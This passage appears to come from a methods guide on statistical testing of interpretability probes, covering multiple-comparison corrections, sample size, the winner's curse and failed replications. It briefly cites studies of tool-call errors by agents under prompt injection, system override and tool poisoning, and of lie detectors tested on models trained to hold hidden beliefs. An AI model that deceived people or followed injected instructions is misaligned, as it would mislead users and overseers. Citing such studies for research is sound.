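If a team has already tested several variants on the same answers, it can correct the p-values. Bonferroni's method multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Holm's method is nearly as simple and never less powerful. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and, with five tests, multiplies the smallest by five, the next by four, and so on. If an adjusted value is lower than the one before it, the team uses the earlier adjusted value instead.

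| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm's calculation | Holm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.020 | 5 × 0.004 | 0.020 |
| 0.011 | 0.055 | 4 × 0.011 | 0.044 |
| 0.020 | 0.100 | 3 × 0.020 | 0.060 |
| 0.030 | 0.150 | 2 × 0.030 | 0.060 |
| 0.200 | 1.000 | 1 × 0.200 | 0.200 |

Four of the five are below 0.05 before correction, two after Holm's and one after Bonferroni's.

Holm's method keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% or less, however the tests are related. Suppose four of the five variants have no real gain. The first of these four to be tested is first or second overall, so the method multiplies its p-value by at least four. A false positive therefore requires at least one of the four p-values to be 0.05/4 or less. The chance of that is at most four times 0.05/4, which is 5%.

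*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) shows how much the correction can change a result. Yen asked a model to split biographies into claims and tested whether a probe could detect when the model replaced a date in the text with a memorized one. Yen compared the probe with random directions because they also scored well on these data. At every layer, the middle 95% of the random directions' AUROCs spanned a range of 0.6 to 0.9.

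In the comparison with faithful claims, the probe had an AUROC of 0.90 at layer 18, with a p-value of 0.046. Holm's correction over 21 layers raised that p-value to 0.93. Only layer 28 remained significant after correction, with its p-value rising from 0.001 to 0.03. It was no longer significant when Yen drew the random directions to match the spread of the activations being tested.

Correcting a permutation test also requires enough shuffles. Yen shuffled the training labels 100 times, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/101, or about 0.01. The correction multiplies this by 21, giving about 0.21, so no result could have been significant. Yen would have needed at least 420 shuffles.

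A correction also doesn't help if the test addresses the wrong hypothesis. In another test, Yen repeatedly shuffled the labels of the claims and took the best AUROC across all layers each time, which gave a p-value of 0.0005. The test corrected properly for the 21 layers, but it showed only that the scores separate the two groups of claims at some layer, which many random directions also do.

### The max-t bootstrap

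Holm's method allows for the worst possible relation between the tests, so it is stricter than necessary when the variants are highly correlated. The max-t bootstrap measures the correlation and uses it:

1. Compute each variant's AUROC difference $\hat\Delta_j$ and its standard error $\text{SE}_j$.
2. Resample the test questions and recompute every variant's difference, $\Delta_j^*$, on that same resample.
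3. Record the largest value of $|\Delta_j^*-\hat\Delta_j|/\text{SE}_j$ across the variants.
4. Repeat about 10,000 times, and let $c$ be the 95th percentile of the recorded values.

The interval for each variant is $\hat\Delta_j\pm c\,\text{SE}_j$. In about 95% of studies that use this method, every interval will contain its true value. The team can therefore pick the best variant after seeing the results and still have a valid interval for it, although the estimate at the interval's centre is still inflated.

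With 28 variants, $c$ is about 3.1 if they are uncorrelated, about 3.0 if every pair has a correlation of 0.5, and about 2.5 if every pair has a correlation of 0.9. If all 28 gave identical scores, $c$ would be 1.96, as for a single test. *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance* (2022) develops a related bootstrap bound for whichever model is selected.

A permutation test can use the maximum in the same way. Robbani shuffled the demographic labels and, for each shuffle, took the highest correlation among 1,024 attention heads, the parts of the model that move information between tokens. This maximum exceeded a threshold of 0.34 to 0.46, depending on the demographic groups, in 5% of shuffles. With the real labels, a head's correlation had to exceed the same threshold, which is much higher than the one for a head chosen in advance.

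Each shuffle must apply to all variants at once, or it destroys the correlation that the test is meant to use. Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026) show in *One Mistake, Three Layers* how a rule that ignores this correlation can fail. They probed the 48 blocks of a protein-structure model to find where information about binding sites first appears. A common rule accepts a signal if it exceeds the 5% threshold at three consecutive layers, which would almost never happen by chance if layers were independent. On their shuffled data, the rule gave a false positive 12–17% of the time. Requiring five consecutive layers reduced this to 4–7%. In simulated data with a weak signal that started at stage 20, the three-layer rule placed its start at stage 1.

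### False-discovery control for exploratory sweeps

A team looking for promising layers to study further may tolerate a few false positives. It can use the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which controls the false-discovery rate, the average share of false positives among the results called significant. The method compares the smallest of $k$ p-values with $0.05/k$, the second smallest with $2\times0.05/k$, and so on. The largest p-value that meets its threshold counts as significant, as do all smaller ones.

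For the five p-values above, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The first four p-values pass, compared with two under Holm's method. The usual guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively correlated in certain ways, and such correlation is plausible for neighbouring layers.

The share of significant results that survives correction varies between studies. *ProactBench* (2026) tested 36 correlations between benchmark scores and found 33 significant without correction, 33 after Benjamini–Hochberg and 26 after Holm. In the EEG study, Jeon and colleagues tested whether pretraining helped in 30 combinations of model and dataset. Nine intervals excluded zero before correction, and five results remained significant after Benjamini–Hochberg.

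If no variant has a real gain, the method limits the chance of any false positives to 5%, as Holm does. But if 40 layers pass, about two could be false positives, with no indication of which. The method is therefore suitable for choosing layers to retest on new data, but not for claiming that one chosen layer beats output confidence.

### The cost in labelled answers

Bonferroni's correction over 28 variants raises the significance threshold from 1.96 to 3.12 standard errors. For 80% power, the true gain must then be $3.12+0.84=3.96$ standard errors instead of 2.80, which multiplies the required sample by $(3.96/2.80)^2=2.0$. Detecting an AUROC gain from 0.75 to 0.80, with a correlation of 0.5 between the probe's and the baseline's AUROC estimates, therefore requires about 680 answers per class instead of 340.

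| Variants and correction | Answers per class |
|---|---|
| One variant, no correction | 340 |
| 5 variants, Bonferroni | 505 |
| 28 variants, Bonferroni | 680 |
| 28 variants with a correlation of 0.9, max-t | 490 |
| 480 variants, Bonferroni | 970 |

These numbers are the power to detect a real gain in one particular variant. If several variants have real gains, the chance of detecting at least one is higher.

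With 680 answers per class, a team could instead use half to pick a variant and the other half for a single uncorrected test. Both plans give about 80% power to detect a gain of 0.05, though the split does so only if the variant picked on the validation half has that gain. Only the split gives an unbiased estimate of the gain. When the variants are highly correlated, max-t needs fewer answers than an even split, although a smaller validation set might also be enough.

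### Seventy-two comparisons on one benchmark

Bhandari and Lingthep tested whether probes can detect when an AI agent makes a wrong tool call, such as choosing the wrong tool or giving it the wrong arguments. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks in simulated workspaces, banks, travel services and Slack channels. Three models attempted the tasks under four conditions, one benign and three in which an attacker interfered.

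Bhandari and Lingthep trained a logistic regression probe on last-layer activations at the last token before the tool call. They trained it only on benign attempts and used five-fold cross-validation, keeping each task's data in one fold. Because they fixed the layer and token position, the many comparisons came from the evaluation, not from a search for the best probe.

The baselines were the average entropy of the tool call's tokens, their average log-probability, and disagreement among four generated tool calls. Three models, four conditions, three baselines and two metrics made 72 comparisons. The second metric, average precision, summarises how many flagged steps are real errors as the threshold for flagging moves. These are the AUROCs:

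| Model and condition | Steps | Probe | Entropy | Log-probability | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash, benign | 303 | 0.699 | 0.718 | 0.723 | 0.650 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash, prompt injection | 307 | 0.676 | 0.723 | 0.725 | 0.650 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash, system override | 270 | 0.621 | 0.711 | 0.720 | 0.742 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash, tool poisoning | 323 | 0.711 | 0.733 | 0.738 | 0.721 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, benign | 315 | 0.621 | 0.799 | 0.796 | 0.704 |
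| Qwen2.5-7B, prompt injection | 327 | 0.642 | 0.819 | 0.819 | 0.750 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, system override | 282 | 0.575 | 0.782 | 0.777 | 0.645 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tool poisoning | 331 | 0.642 | 0.799 | 0.796 | 0.726 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, benign | 337 | 0.695 | 0.736 | 0.729 | 0.677 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, prompt injection | 380 | 0.702 | 0.763 | 0.759 | 0.718 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, system override | 309 | 0.431 | 0.758 | 0.744 | 0.730 |
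| Qwen2.5-14B, tool poisoning | 352 | 0.731 | 0.759 | 0.756 | 0.673 |

The probe has the lower AUROC in 32 of the 36 comparisons. In the other four, all against disagreement, its AUROC is higher by at most 0.058. These results are not independent, because every row uses the same 96 groups of steps, one for each task.

The main analysis used a permutation test that swapped the two detectors' scores for whole tasks, and applied Holm's correction separately to the 36 AUROC tests and the 36 average-precision tests. Six results were significant, and in all six the probe did worse than the baseline. All six come from Qwen2.5-14B under system override, where the probe did worse than chance, so they amount to one finding measured against three baselines with two metrics. Each had an adjusted p-value of 0.0036, which is 36 times 1/10,001, the smallest p-value that 10,000 permutations allow.

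In a second analysis, Bhandari and Lingthep ran a max-t bootstrap over all 72 comparisons, resampling whole tasks. This time, 22 intervals excluded zero. They report both counts and attribute the gap to the procedures estimating uncertainty differently.

One likely reason is that max-t, unlike Holm's method, benefits from correlation between the tests. The correlation is strong here, since entropy and log-probability have almost the same AUROC in every row and both metrics use the same scores.

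The permutation test may also have lost power by mixing scores on different scales. Bhandari and Lingthep describe swapping the detectors' scores but do not mention converting them to ranks first. Swapping raw scores can make large differences more common under permutation, so the real difference looks less unusual. For Qwen2.5-7B under system override, the probe's AUROC was 0.207 below entropy's. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, that gap is more than four standard errors if the steps are independent. Accounting for clustering by task would reduce that figure, but it is still surprising that the gap was not significant after Holm's correction.

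The bootstrap could instead be too lenient, because it resamples tasks without retraining the probes and so leaves out the dependence that cross-validation creates. It is therefore unclear whether the 16 additional results hold. Rerunning the permutation test on ranks would show how much of the gap comes from the scales.

### Reused test sets and undisclosed variants

A test set overstates a probe's performance if researchers keep using its scores to improve the probe. A team that tries 28 versions over six months and keeps the best one inflates its result as much as a team that tries 28 at once, even if its paper describes only one probe. Baygin and colleagues list repeated use of one test set among the common causes of overly optimistic results.

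Jeon and colleagues checked probe scores on Lee2019 while developing one of their six EEG models, and they mark that model's Lee2019 results accordingly. The training checkpoint was another variant, because they saved the model at many points during training and kept the version that did best on APAVA. The best versions for the other benchmarks came from different points.

The same thing happens across a field when many teams test their probes on one public benchmark. If no probe had a real gain, each comparison had a standard error of 0.03, and only significant results in favour of probes were published, the published gains would average 0.07. No team could correct for this alone, because it does not know how many others tried and failed. Testing on new questions would prevent it, as would a hidden test set with a limit on each team's submissions.

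Readers cannot correct a p-value without knowing how many variants the team tried, but they can work out the largest number for which it would remain significant. Under Bonferroni's method, that number is $0.05/p$, so a p-value of 0.01 allows for five variants and one of 0.001 allows for 50. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, the weakest main result is an AUROC of 0.686 on 423 examples, with a p-value against chance of about $2\times10^{-13}$. No realistic number of undisclosed layers could explain that result. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* reports 0.842 for the best layer of one model and 0.838 for token entropy, on 19 programming problems. Picking the best layer could easily account for a lead of 0.004, and the researchers do not claim that it is significant.

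### What preregistration can and cannot fix

To preregister a study, a team records its hypotheses, variants, baseline, margin and test before seeing the results. The simplest plan is to test a single statistic. *Excess Separability* (2026) combines its probe results into one preregistered statistic, so it needs no correction across layers. It uses the Benjamini–Hochberg method only when auditing several models or benchmarks.

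A plan with many tests still needs a correction. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a study of protein models, froze a plan with 57 tests in four groups before looking at how results changed with depth, and committed to reporting every planned depth result. It applied Holm's method within each group, which limits the chance of any false positive in that group to 5%, but the chance of at least one across the four groups could be as high as 20%.

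A criterion fixed in advance can also stop researchers from overstating a partial success. Yen had required the probe to beat the random directions on at least half of the layers. It did not, so Yen rejected the claim that most layers carry the signal, although the result at layer 28 alone could have been reported as a positive finding.

A preregistered measure can still be uninformative. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues fixed their five-layer rule using simulated data before applying it to the protein model. The signal was present from the first block for all four types of protein, so the rule could not distinguish between the types. They had to rely on a secondary measure, which they had defined after inspecting only one of the four types.

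A preregistered study can still have a weak baseline, too few wrong answers or faulty labels. If the test questions are public, the team may already know which layers do well on them, which would make the plan only partly independent of the data. Preregistration works best with questions that nobody has used to evaluate a probe. It can also commit the team to specific data-processing steps, which matter for the circuit findings in the next section that change with analysis choices.

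## Interpretability claims that shrank or failed when tested again

A result that just reaches p = 0.05 has at best about an even chance of reaching it again. Suppose a probe beats output confidence by exactly 1.96 standard errors, and another team repeats the study with the same number of new answers. If the true gain equals the first estimate, the new estimate is equally likely to fall above or below the significance threshold.

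### Why significant gains shrink

The chance is usually lower than that, because significant estimates from small studies tend to be too high. With a true gain of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.03, an estimate must be at least 0.059 to be significant, nearly three times the true gain. Only about 10% of such studies would show a significant gain for the probe, and those gains would average 0.073. A repeat of the same size would also have about a 10% chance of showing a significant gain.

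More data reduces the exaggeration. The table is based on an assumed true gain of 0.02 over a baseline AUROC of 0.75 and an assumed correlation of 0.5 between the two AUROC estimates.

| Answers per class | Standard error | Chance of a significant gain | Average significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 127 | 0.030 | 10% | 0.073 |
| 507 | 0.015 | 27% | 0.039 |
| 2,240 | 0.007 | 80% | 0.022 |

This exaggeration is called the winner's curse. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (Vu and Faridani, 2026) estimated its effect in experimental economics, psychology and experimental social science. For a finding with p = 0.05, a repeat of the same size had a 10% to 25% chance of being significant in the same direction, depending on the field. In experimental economics, which did best, the chance was 40% at p = 0.01 and reached 80% only when the p-value was below 0.00006. These estimates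 predicted the outcomes of real replications better than prediction markets did.

They attribute the low rates to low statistical power, not publication bias. Journals' preference for significant results changes how many findings with p = 0.05 are published, but not the mix of large and small true effects among those findings. Economics studies with larger samples had higher rates, at 34% for randomised trials and 43% to 50% for observational studies.

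A failed replication is also weak evidence that an effect is absent. In experimental economics, a finding with p = 0.05 has a 16% chance of reflecting an effect close to zero. A statistically insignificant replication raises that chance only to 21%, while a significant one lowers it to 2%.

Vu and Faridani's data contain no probe studies, so their percentages do not apply directly to probe research. But low power is common in probe studies too. For example, the physics study by Mishra and colleagues had only about a 15% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.05.

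### A probe retested by its author

Kirin tested one probe repeatedly, on new questions and against stronger baselines. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and is "looped", which means it passes each token through the same layers four times. The main task is a set of synthetic logic questions in which the model uses given facts and if-then rules to decide whether a statement is true, false or undetermined. Kirin sampled four answers per question and trained probes to predict which answers would be correct.

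The first tests used the activations for all the text up to the line where the model gives its final answer. Later tests used only the first 48 tokens of the reasoning. The intervals come from resampling whole questions.

| Text the probe covers | Questions | Baseline | Gain in AUROC, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the final-answer line | First 170 | Length and token probabilities | 0.141 (0.004 to 0.290) |
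| Up to the final-answer line | 510 new | Same | 0.095 (0.038 to 0.157) |
| Up to the final-answer line | 599 more | Same | 0.095 (0.012 to 0.177) |
| Up to the final-answer line | Same 599 | Same, plus proof depth and prompt length | 0.032 (−0.031 to 0.098) |
| First 48 tokens | Same 599 | Token probabilities | 0.243 (0.129 to 0.365) |
| First 48 tokens | 1,164 new | Token probabilities | 0.153 (0.047 to 0.259) |
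| First 48 tokens | Same 1,164 | Token probabilities and six question features | 0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) |

The first result was based on about 19 wrong held-out answers. Its interval implies a standard error of about 0.073, so a gain had to be about 0.14 to reach significance. If the true gain was 0.095, as both later sets suggest, the first test had roughly a one-in-four chance of a significant result, and any significant estimate would have been too high by about half or more. A drop like the one from 0.141 to 0.095 is therefore to be expected after a small study. The new data still confirmed that the probe beat this baseline.

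The drop from 0.095 to 0.032 has a different cause. Kirin added proof depth and prompt length to the baseline, which had measured neither directly. Questions with deeper proofs and longer prompts produce more errors. After the addition, the gain on the 599 questions could not be distinguished from zero. On the earlier 680 questions (the first 170 and the 510 new ones), the gain after the same addition was 0.106, with an interval of 0.054 to 0.165. The two gains differ by 0.074 with a standard error of about 0.043, so chance could explain why difficulty seemed to matter in one set and not in the other.

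Kirin also found that 56% of 1,557 answers to the 510 new questions had stated the correct conclusion in the reasoning, before the final-answer line. The probe could have succeeded by recognising a conclusion that was already stated, so its AUROC did not show that it could predict errors in advance. More questions would not have fixed this, so Kirin moved the test to the first 48 tokens and left out answers that a detection program found had already stated a conclusion.

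### Difficulty and the order of the folds

The 48-token probe led by 0.243 on the 599 questions, where the held-out set had 45 wrong answers, and by 0.153 on the 1,164 new questions, where it had 59. The two leads differ by little more than one standard error. The sets also differ in difficulty, because all the new questions had proofs of depth three or four.

These were AUROC differences, although Kirin had set out to measure how much adding the probe improved the baseline. The software had compressed the activations and the baseline's features together. On the first 170 questions, this left the baseline's features with 0.011% of the weight, so the "combined" classifier scored the same as the probe alone.

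For the last row of the table, Kirin compressed only the activations and gave the baseline six facts about each question, including its proof depth and the number of rules. These facts raised the baseline's AUROC from 0.530 to 0.681 and cut the lead of the probe, which scored 0.683, from 0.153 to 0.002. Adding the probe to the stronger baseline raised AUROC by 0.053 to 0.734, but the interval for that gain just includes zero. One of the six facts is which option is correct. Including it is a fair control for a scientific test, but a monitor would not have this information for a new question.

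Whether that lift was significant depended on how the software divided questions among the cross-validation folds. Kirin had fixed the analysis code in advance, but the code didn't specify how to divide questions with equal numbers of answers, and different computers could do it differently. Kirin then tried 31 random orders. The lift stayed between 0.052 and 0.064, but the interval excluded zero in 16 of the 31 orders, so a team that ran the code once could have reported either result in good faith.

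The estimate barely changed between orders, so the remedy is a larger test set. Based on the interval's width, detecting a lift of 0.053 with 80% power would take about 140 wrong held-out answers instead of 59. Kirin had already used every remaining question of this type at those proof depths.

Relabelling a few answers could also change a baseline's score a lot. Kirin fine-tuned a language model on the visible text to serve as a text classifier, and it reached an AUROC of 0.770 on the 599 questions, level with the probe. The model that answered the questions often keeps writing after it has answered, so Kirin also labelled each answer by its first stated conclusion instead of its last. This changed 77 of 1,745 labels and left 29 wrong answers in the held-out data. The text classifier's AUROC fell to 0.523, while the probe's rose slightly.

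*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* also found that hidden states add little once the baseline accounts for difficulty. It looked within single categories of question, where difficulty varies less. Hidden states raised the accuracy of predicting which answers were correct by 3.0 percentage points in one category and lowered it by 2.5 in another, both within the noise between folds.

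### What survived within questions

Comparing two answers to the same question removes differences in question difficulty. Kirin paired correct answers with wrong ones, and the probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs (interval 64% to 83%). A baseline using token probabilities and question features did so in 52%. The probe's result hardly depended on the folds, staying at 73% or 74% in all 31 orders. When every answer was scored with a probe trained on other questions, the correct answer scored higher in 71% of 237 pairs, and in 68% of 209 pairs from the 599-question set.

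The probe's surviving signal may mostly reflect reasoning that is about to rush to a conclusion. In 185 of the 237 pairs, the wrong answer stated its conclusion earlier than the correct one, and the probe ordered 76% of those pairs correctly. It ordered only 52% of the other 52 pairs correctly, about the same as guessing. A word-frequency classifier on the same 48 tokens ordered 75% of the held-out pairs correctly, so the activations are not needed to find this signal.

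The result was less certain on a second model in the same family, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, where the probe ordered 57% of 102 pairs correctly, with an interval of 46% to 67%. This was not a direct replication, because the model and its opening text were both different. In most of the 20 openings that Kirin read, the model was still generating extra answer options and had not started to reason. The result therefore doesn't contradict the original finding about Ouro-RLTT, but gives no support for extending it to other models.

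The mathematics results had faulty labels. In the original test on 170 school problems, the probe added 0.066 to the baseline, with an interval that excluded zero. But the test had stopped each answer after 224 tokens and counted many unfinished answers as wrong. On 600 other problems, doubling the limit raised the share of correct answers from 61% to 94%. The original probe had therefore partly been predicting which answers would reach the limit. With better labels and 2,000 new problems, the gain was 0.059, with an interval of −0.039 to 0.156, which includes zero. This does not replicate the original result, although the gains are almost the same size, because the two tests measured different things.

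### Errors that more data would not have fixed

Kirin's earlier work on the same family of models needed much larger corrections. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) retested detectors that predict which of two replies a person preferred. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, where guessing would give 50%.

| Detector | First reported | Corrected | Main fault |
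|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the difference between the replies | 84.5% | 61.5% | Related rows in training and test data |
| Linear probe on one reply at a time | 21.75% | 54.9% | Related rows in training and test data |
| Small neural network comparing the replies | 95.2% | 64.7% | Preferred reply always shown first |

For the probe on differences, Kirin had made two rows from each pair of replies, one with the difference between their activations and one with the sign of that difference reversed. A random split often put one row in the training set and the other in the test set. This probe has no constant term, so reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the score. If the probe learns the right answer for the training row, it also gets the reversed row right.

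The original test of that probe had 1,000 rows, which would give a 95% interval of about two percentage points on each side of 84.5%. The corrected figure is 23 points lower. A larger test set, split the same way, would only have narrowed the interval around the wrong value.

The same kind of leak pushed the single-reply probe well below chance. Most test replies had a partner in the training set that came from the same conversation but had the opposite label. The probe identified the conversation and tended to predict the partner's label. Kirin had originally interpreted the below-chance score as evidence about how the model represents preference.

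The neural network had learned to favour whichever reply came first. Kirin had trained it with the replies in random order but tested it with the preferred reply always first. Repeating that test gave 94.9%, but swapping the replies gave 19.2%. Averaging each pair's score over both orders removes the bias.

A retest can introduce its own errors. Kirin's first correction cut off the end of long conversations, where the two replies differ, which made the two texts identical in 615 of the 8,000 test pairs. The texts in another 34 pairs were already identical. The scoring rule counted all 649 pairs as errors, which made the corrected probe look four to five points worse than it was.

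### Truth probes and negated sentences

Probes for truth can also fail when the test sentences change slightly. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained small neural networks to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. They used 6,084 statements on six topics and tested each probe on a topic left out of its training. In *Still no lie detector for language models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2025) rebuilt the probes on a larger model with the original code and data, and confirmed the good results on ordinary statements.

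Adding the word "not" to the statements lowered accuracy at one layer from 82% to 37% on scientific facts and from 77% to 46% on companies. The company test used 550 negated statements, which gives a standard error of about two percentage points, so sampling error cannot explain the drop. Adding the negated company statements to the training data raised accuracy on negated facts only to 57%.

The most likely cause is that truth was confounded with other properties in the original data, such as being an ordinary sentence about a familiar association. "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth does not orbit the sun" contain almost the same words but have opposite labels, so a probe that detects familiar associations will get one of them wrong. Adding more statements of the original kind would not have removed the confound.

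*Truth is universal* later introduced a classifier for this problem and reports 94% accuracy at distinguishing simple true and false statements. But a detector that handles negation can still fail on another kind of lie. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four detectors: two activation probes, a classifier on log-probabilities, and a language model that judges the written reasoning. All four did better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie.

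Cooney then used 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradict their statements. The probes and the log-probability classifier both did much worse on these. The judge still had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82, partly because Cooney had used the models' written reasoning to verify their beliefs. Even a large comparison on prompted lies does not establish which detector works better on trained deception.

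### A training objective that fits any feature

Another approach tried to find what a model knows without any labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which writes each question twice, once answered "yes" and once "no". It trains a probe to give the two versions probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true, using the loss

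$$\left[p^+-(1-p^-)\right]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when one of them is close to zero, which prevents the probe from always outputting 0.5. The hope was that few features other than truth would meet both conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of a question can behave this way. For example, a probe could output $p^+=1$ and $p^-=0$ when the question mentions an animal, and the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms of the loss would then be zero for every question, the lowest possible value, even though the probe's output doesn't depend on which answer is true.

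The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested this on film reviews, where the probe should learn whether a review is positive. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the 50 training runs produced a probe that identified the added word perfectly. When the prompt included a character's opinion, the probes predicted that opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

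Those experiments added a conspicuous distraction to the text, and the method still did well on the unmodified prompts. But Levinstein and Herrmann saw a similar failure without adding a distraction. Their probes, trained on pairs of statements and negations, learned which version contained the negation. The objective does not single out truth, so neither more questions nor a tighter interval on the probe's accuracy can fix the problem.

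### Sparse autoencoders against stronger baselines

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. People can often describe these features in words, and researchers hoped that probes built on them would need less data or generalise better than ordinary probes. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues note in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that the earlier successes on practical tasks each came from a detailed study of a single example, and that the baselines varied in quality.

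They tested the idea on 113 datasets, with at least 100 test examples in each and 1,945 on average. For each dataset, they chose the one of several ordinary methods with the highest AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on the test data. They then repeated the procedure with sparse-autoencoder probes among the candidates. Comparing the two results measures what these probes add to the ordinary methods.

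With plenty of balanced training data, the procedure chose a sparse-autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUROC fell slightly. Sparse-autoencoder probes also did not improve the average when training data was scarce or unbalanced. With mislabelled data, they did no better than logistic regression. They often did worse when the test text differed from the training text, for example in language.

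The new probes did better on some datasets, so a study that used only one of those datasets could have reported a real advantage that does not hold in general. The evidence for a claim about probing methods depends on the number of datasets as well as the number of examples in each.

Sparse autoencoders had also seemed useful for finding mislabelled data and detecting properties spread over several tokens, but Kantamneni and colleagues matched those results with better ordinary baselines. The earlier optimism therefore most likely came from weak baselines and too few tasks. The negative result applies to probing with the autoencoders they tested, and they do not rule out other uses.

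### Few failures traced to small samples

Few published retests show that a small evaluation set caused the original result. Showing this requires repeating the same analysis on more data from the same source, but most retests also change the baseline, the wording or the model. Kirin's drop from 0.141 to 0.095 comes close to showing it, but the two results are compatible.

Kirin revisited eleven headline claims in the work on preferences, and the listed cause was "small sample" for only one. That claim, based on 500 pairs, was that the replies people rejected were longer on average. Across the full 8,552 test pairs, people preferred the longer reply 52.9% of the time.

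Even there, the small sample probably does not explain everything. In the same 500 pairs, people preferred the reply with the larger activations only 43% of the time, compared with 52.3% in the full set. That gap is about four standard errors for a random sample of 500, so probably either the 500 pairs were unrepresentative or the measurement changed.

The clearest case of evaluation set size changing a conclusion concerns similarity between models. Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that vision and language models represent the world more similarly as they improve. Using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, they found each item's nearest neighbours in each model's representation and counted how many the two models shared.

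*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the comparison with a million items and found that the tendency of better language models to agree more with vision models became much weaker. The researchers conclude that the agreement is coarse, meaning that models may group pictures of dogs together without agreeing on which dogs are most alike.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that at least part of the collapse comes from enlarging the set while keeping the number of neighbours fixed. If the measure uses the ten nearest neighbours, for example, these are the closest 1% of 1,024 items but the closest 0.001% of a million, so agreement on the larger set requires much finer distinctions.

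Adding answers from the same source makes an AUROC estimate more precise but leaves its expected value unchanged. The neighbour measure, however, is defined for a set of a given size, so its results on 1,024 and a million items can both be correct.

Researchers also disagree about a second measure, which compares the similarities among all items at once. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) attributes this measure's upward trend largely to the greater width and depth of larger models, but finds that the agreement between near neighbours remains after correcting for both. *From Plato to Aristotle* finds that the corrected trend is still upward with the original data processing, and considers the question open.

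### Probes on random networks

A probe can succeed on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis that didn't correct for multiple comparisons found "brain activity" that predicted the emotions in the photographs.

For a language-model version, the researchers gave BERT, an older model, random weights and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Several components of the activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at p < 0.05. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance. Correcting for the number of components would remove the correlations, but some other effects in random networks are well above chance and survive such corrections.

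This is possible because random weights still turn different words into different activations. A probe can learn that the activations for "wonderful" go with positive reviews, even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment. A score above 0.5 therefore does not show that training gave the model the information.

The control is to train the same probe on the same architecture with random weights, using the same data and splits. Suppose the probe has an AUROC of 0.78 on the trained model and 0.74 on the random one. The model's learned weights then account for only 0.04 of the 0.28 by which the probe beats chance, and that 0.04 needs its own paired interval. Repeating the control with several random networks also shows how much its AUROC varies.

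For a probe that predicts errors, the random-network control serves much the same purpose as the text-classifier baseline. A random network's activations don't encode knowledge of whether an answer is right, but they can still reveal the question's topic and wording. A probe that only matches this control may still be useful as a monitor, but a text classifier might work as well.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes sampling and seed variation from three other problems: explanations that fit poorly, incompatible explanations that fit equally well, and measurements that do not match the claim. A larger sample helps with sampling and seed variation, while the random-network control mainly addresses the mismatch between measurement and claim.

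### Circuits that depend on the analysis

Two researchers with the same model and data can reach different conclusions because they make different reasonable choices. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured this for circuits, which are small sets of a model's internal connections that supposedly explain a behaviour. The study used GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 such connections, and a task in which the model completes a sentence with the right person's name.

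Mahale varied seven choices, including the method for finding a circuit, the way of disabling connections, the measure of success and the sample of prompts. The options, all from published software, gave 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how many components it involves.

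If $n_c$ of the $N$ combinations lead to statement $c$, the chance that two randomly chosen combinations lead to different statements is

$$F=1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

The result was 73.2%. The most common statement, from 41% of the combinations, was that the behaviour was in the early layers. The next most common, from 28%, was that it was in the late layers. Half of all pairs of circuits shared 4% or less of their connections.

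Fixing the measure of success reduced the disagreement most, but only to 59.4%. Part of the remaining disagreement arose because the circuits differed in size. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about the location. Random circuits of the same size disagreed more often, at 38.2%, so the circuits contain information.

Fixing the sample of prompts lowered the disagreement by less than 0.1 percentage points, so an interval from resampling prompts would have been narrow and missed nearly all of the uncertainty. The percentages are specific to one model and one task. They also depend on which combinations produced a circuit, and 52% of those that did used the same one of the four measures of success.

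Probe studies involve similar choices, such as how to label answers, average tokens, fit the baseline and divide the data into folds. A team can recompute its gain under each reasonable option and report the whole range. Kirin's 31 fold orders varied only the last of these choices, and that alone changed whether the gain was significant.
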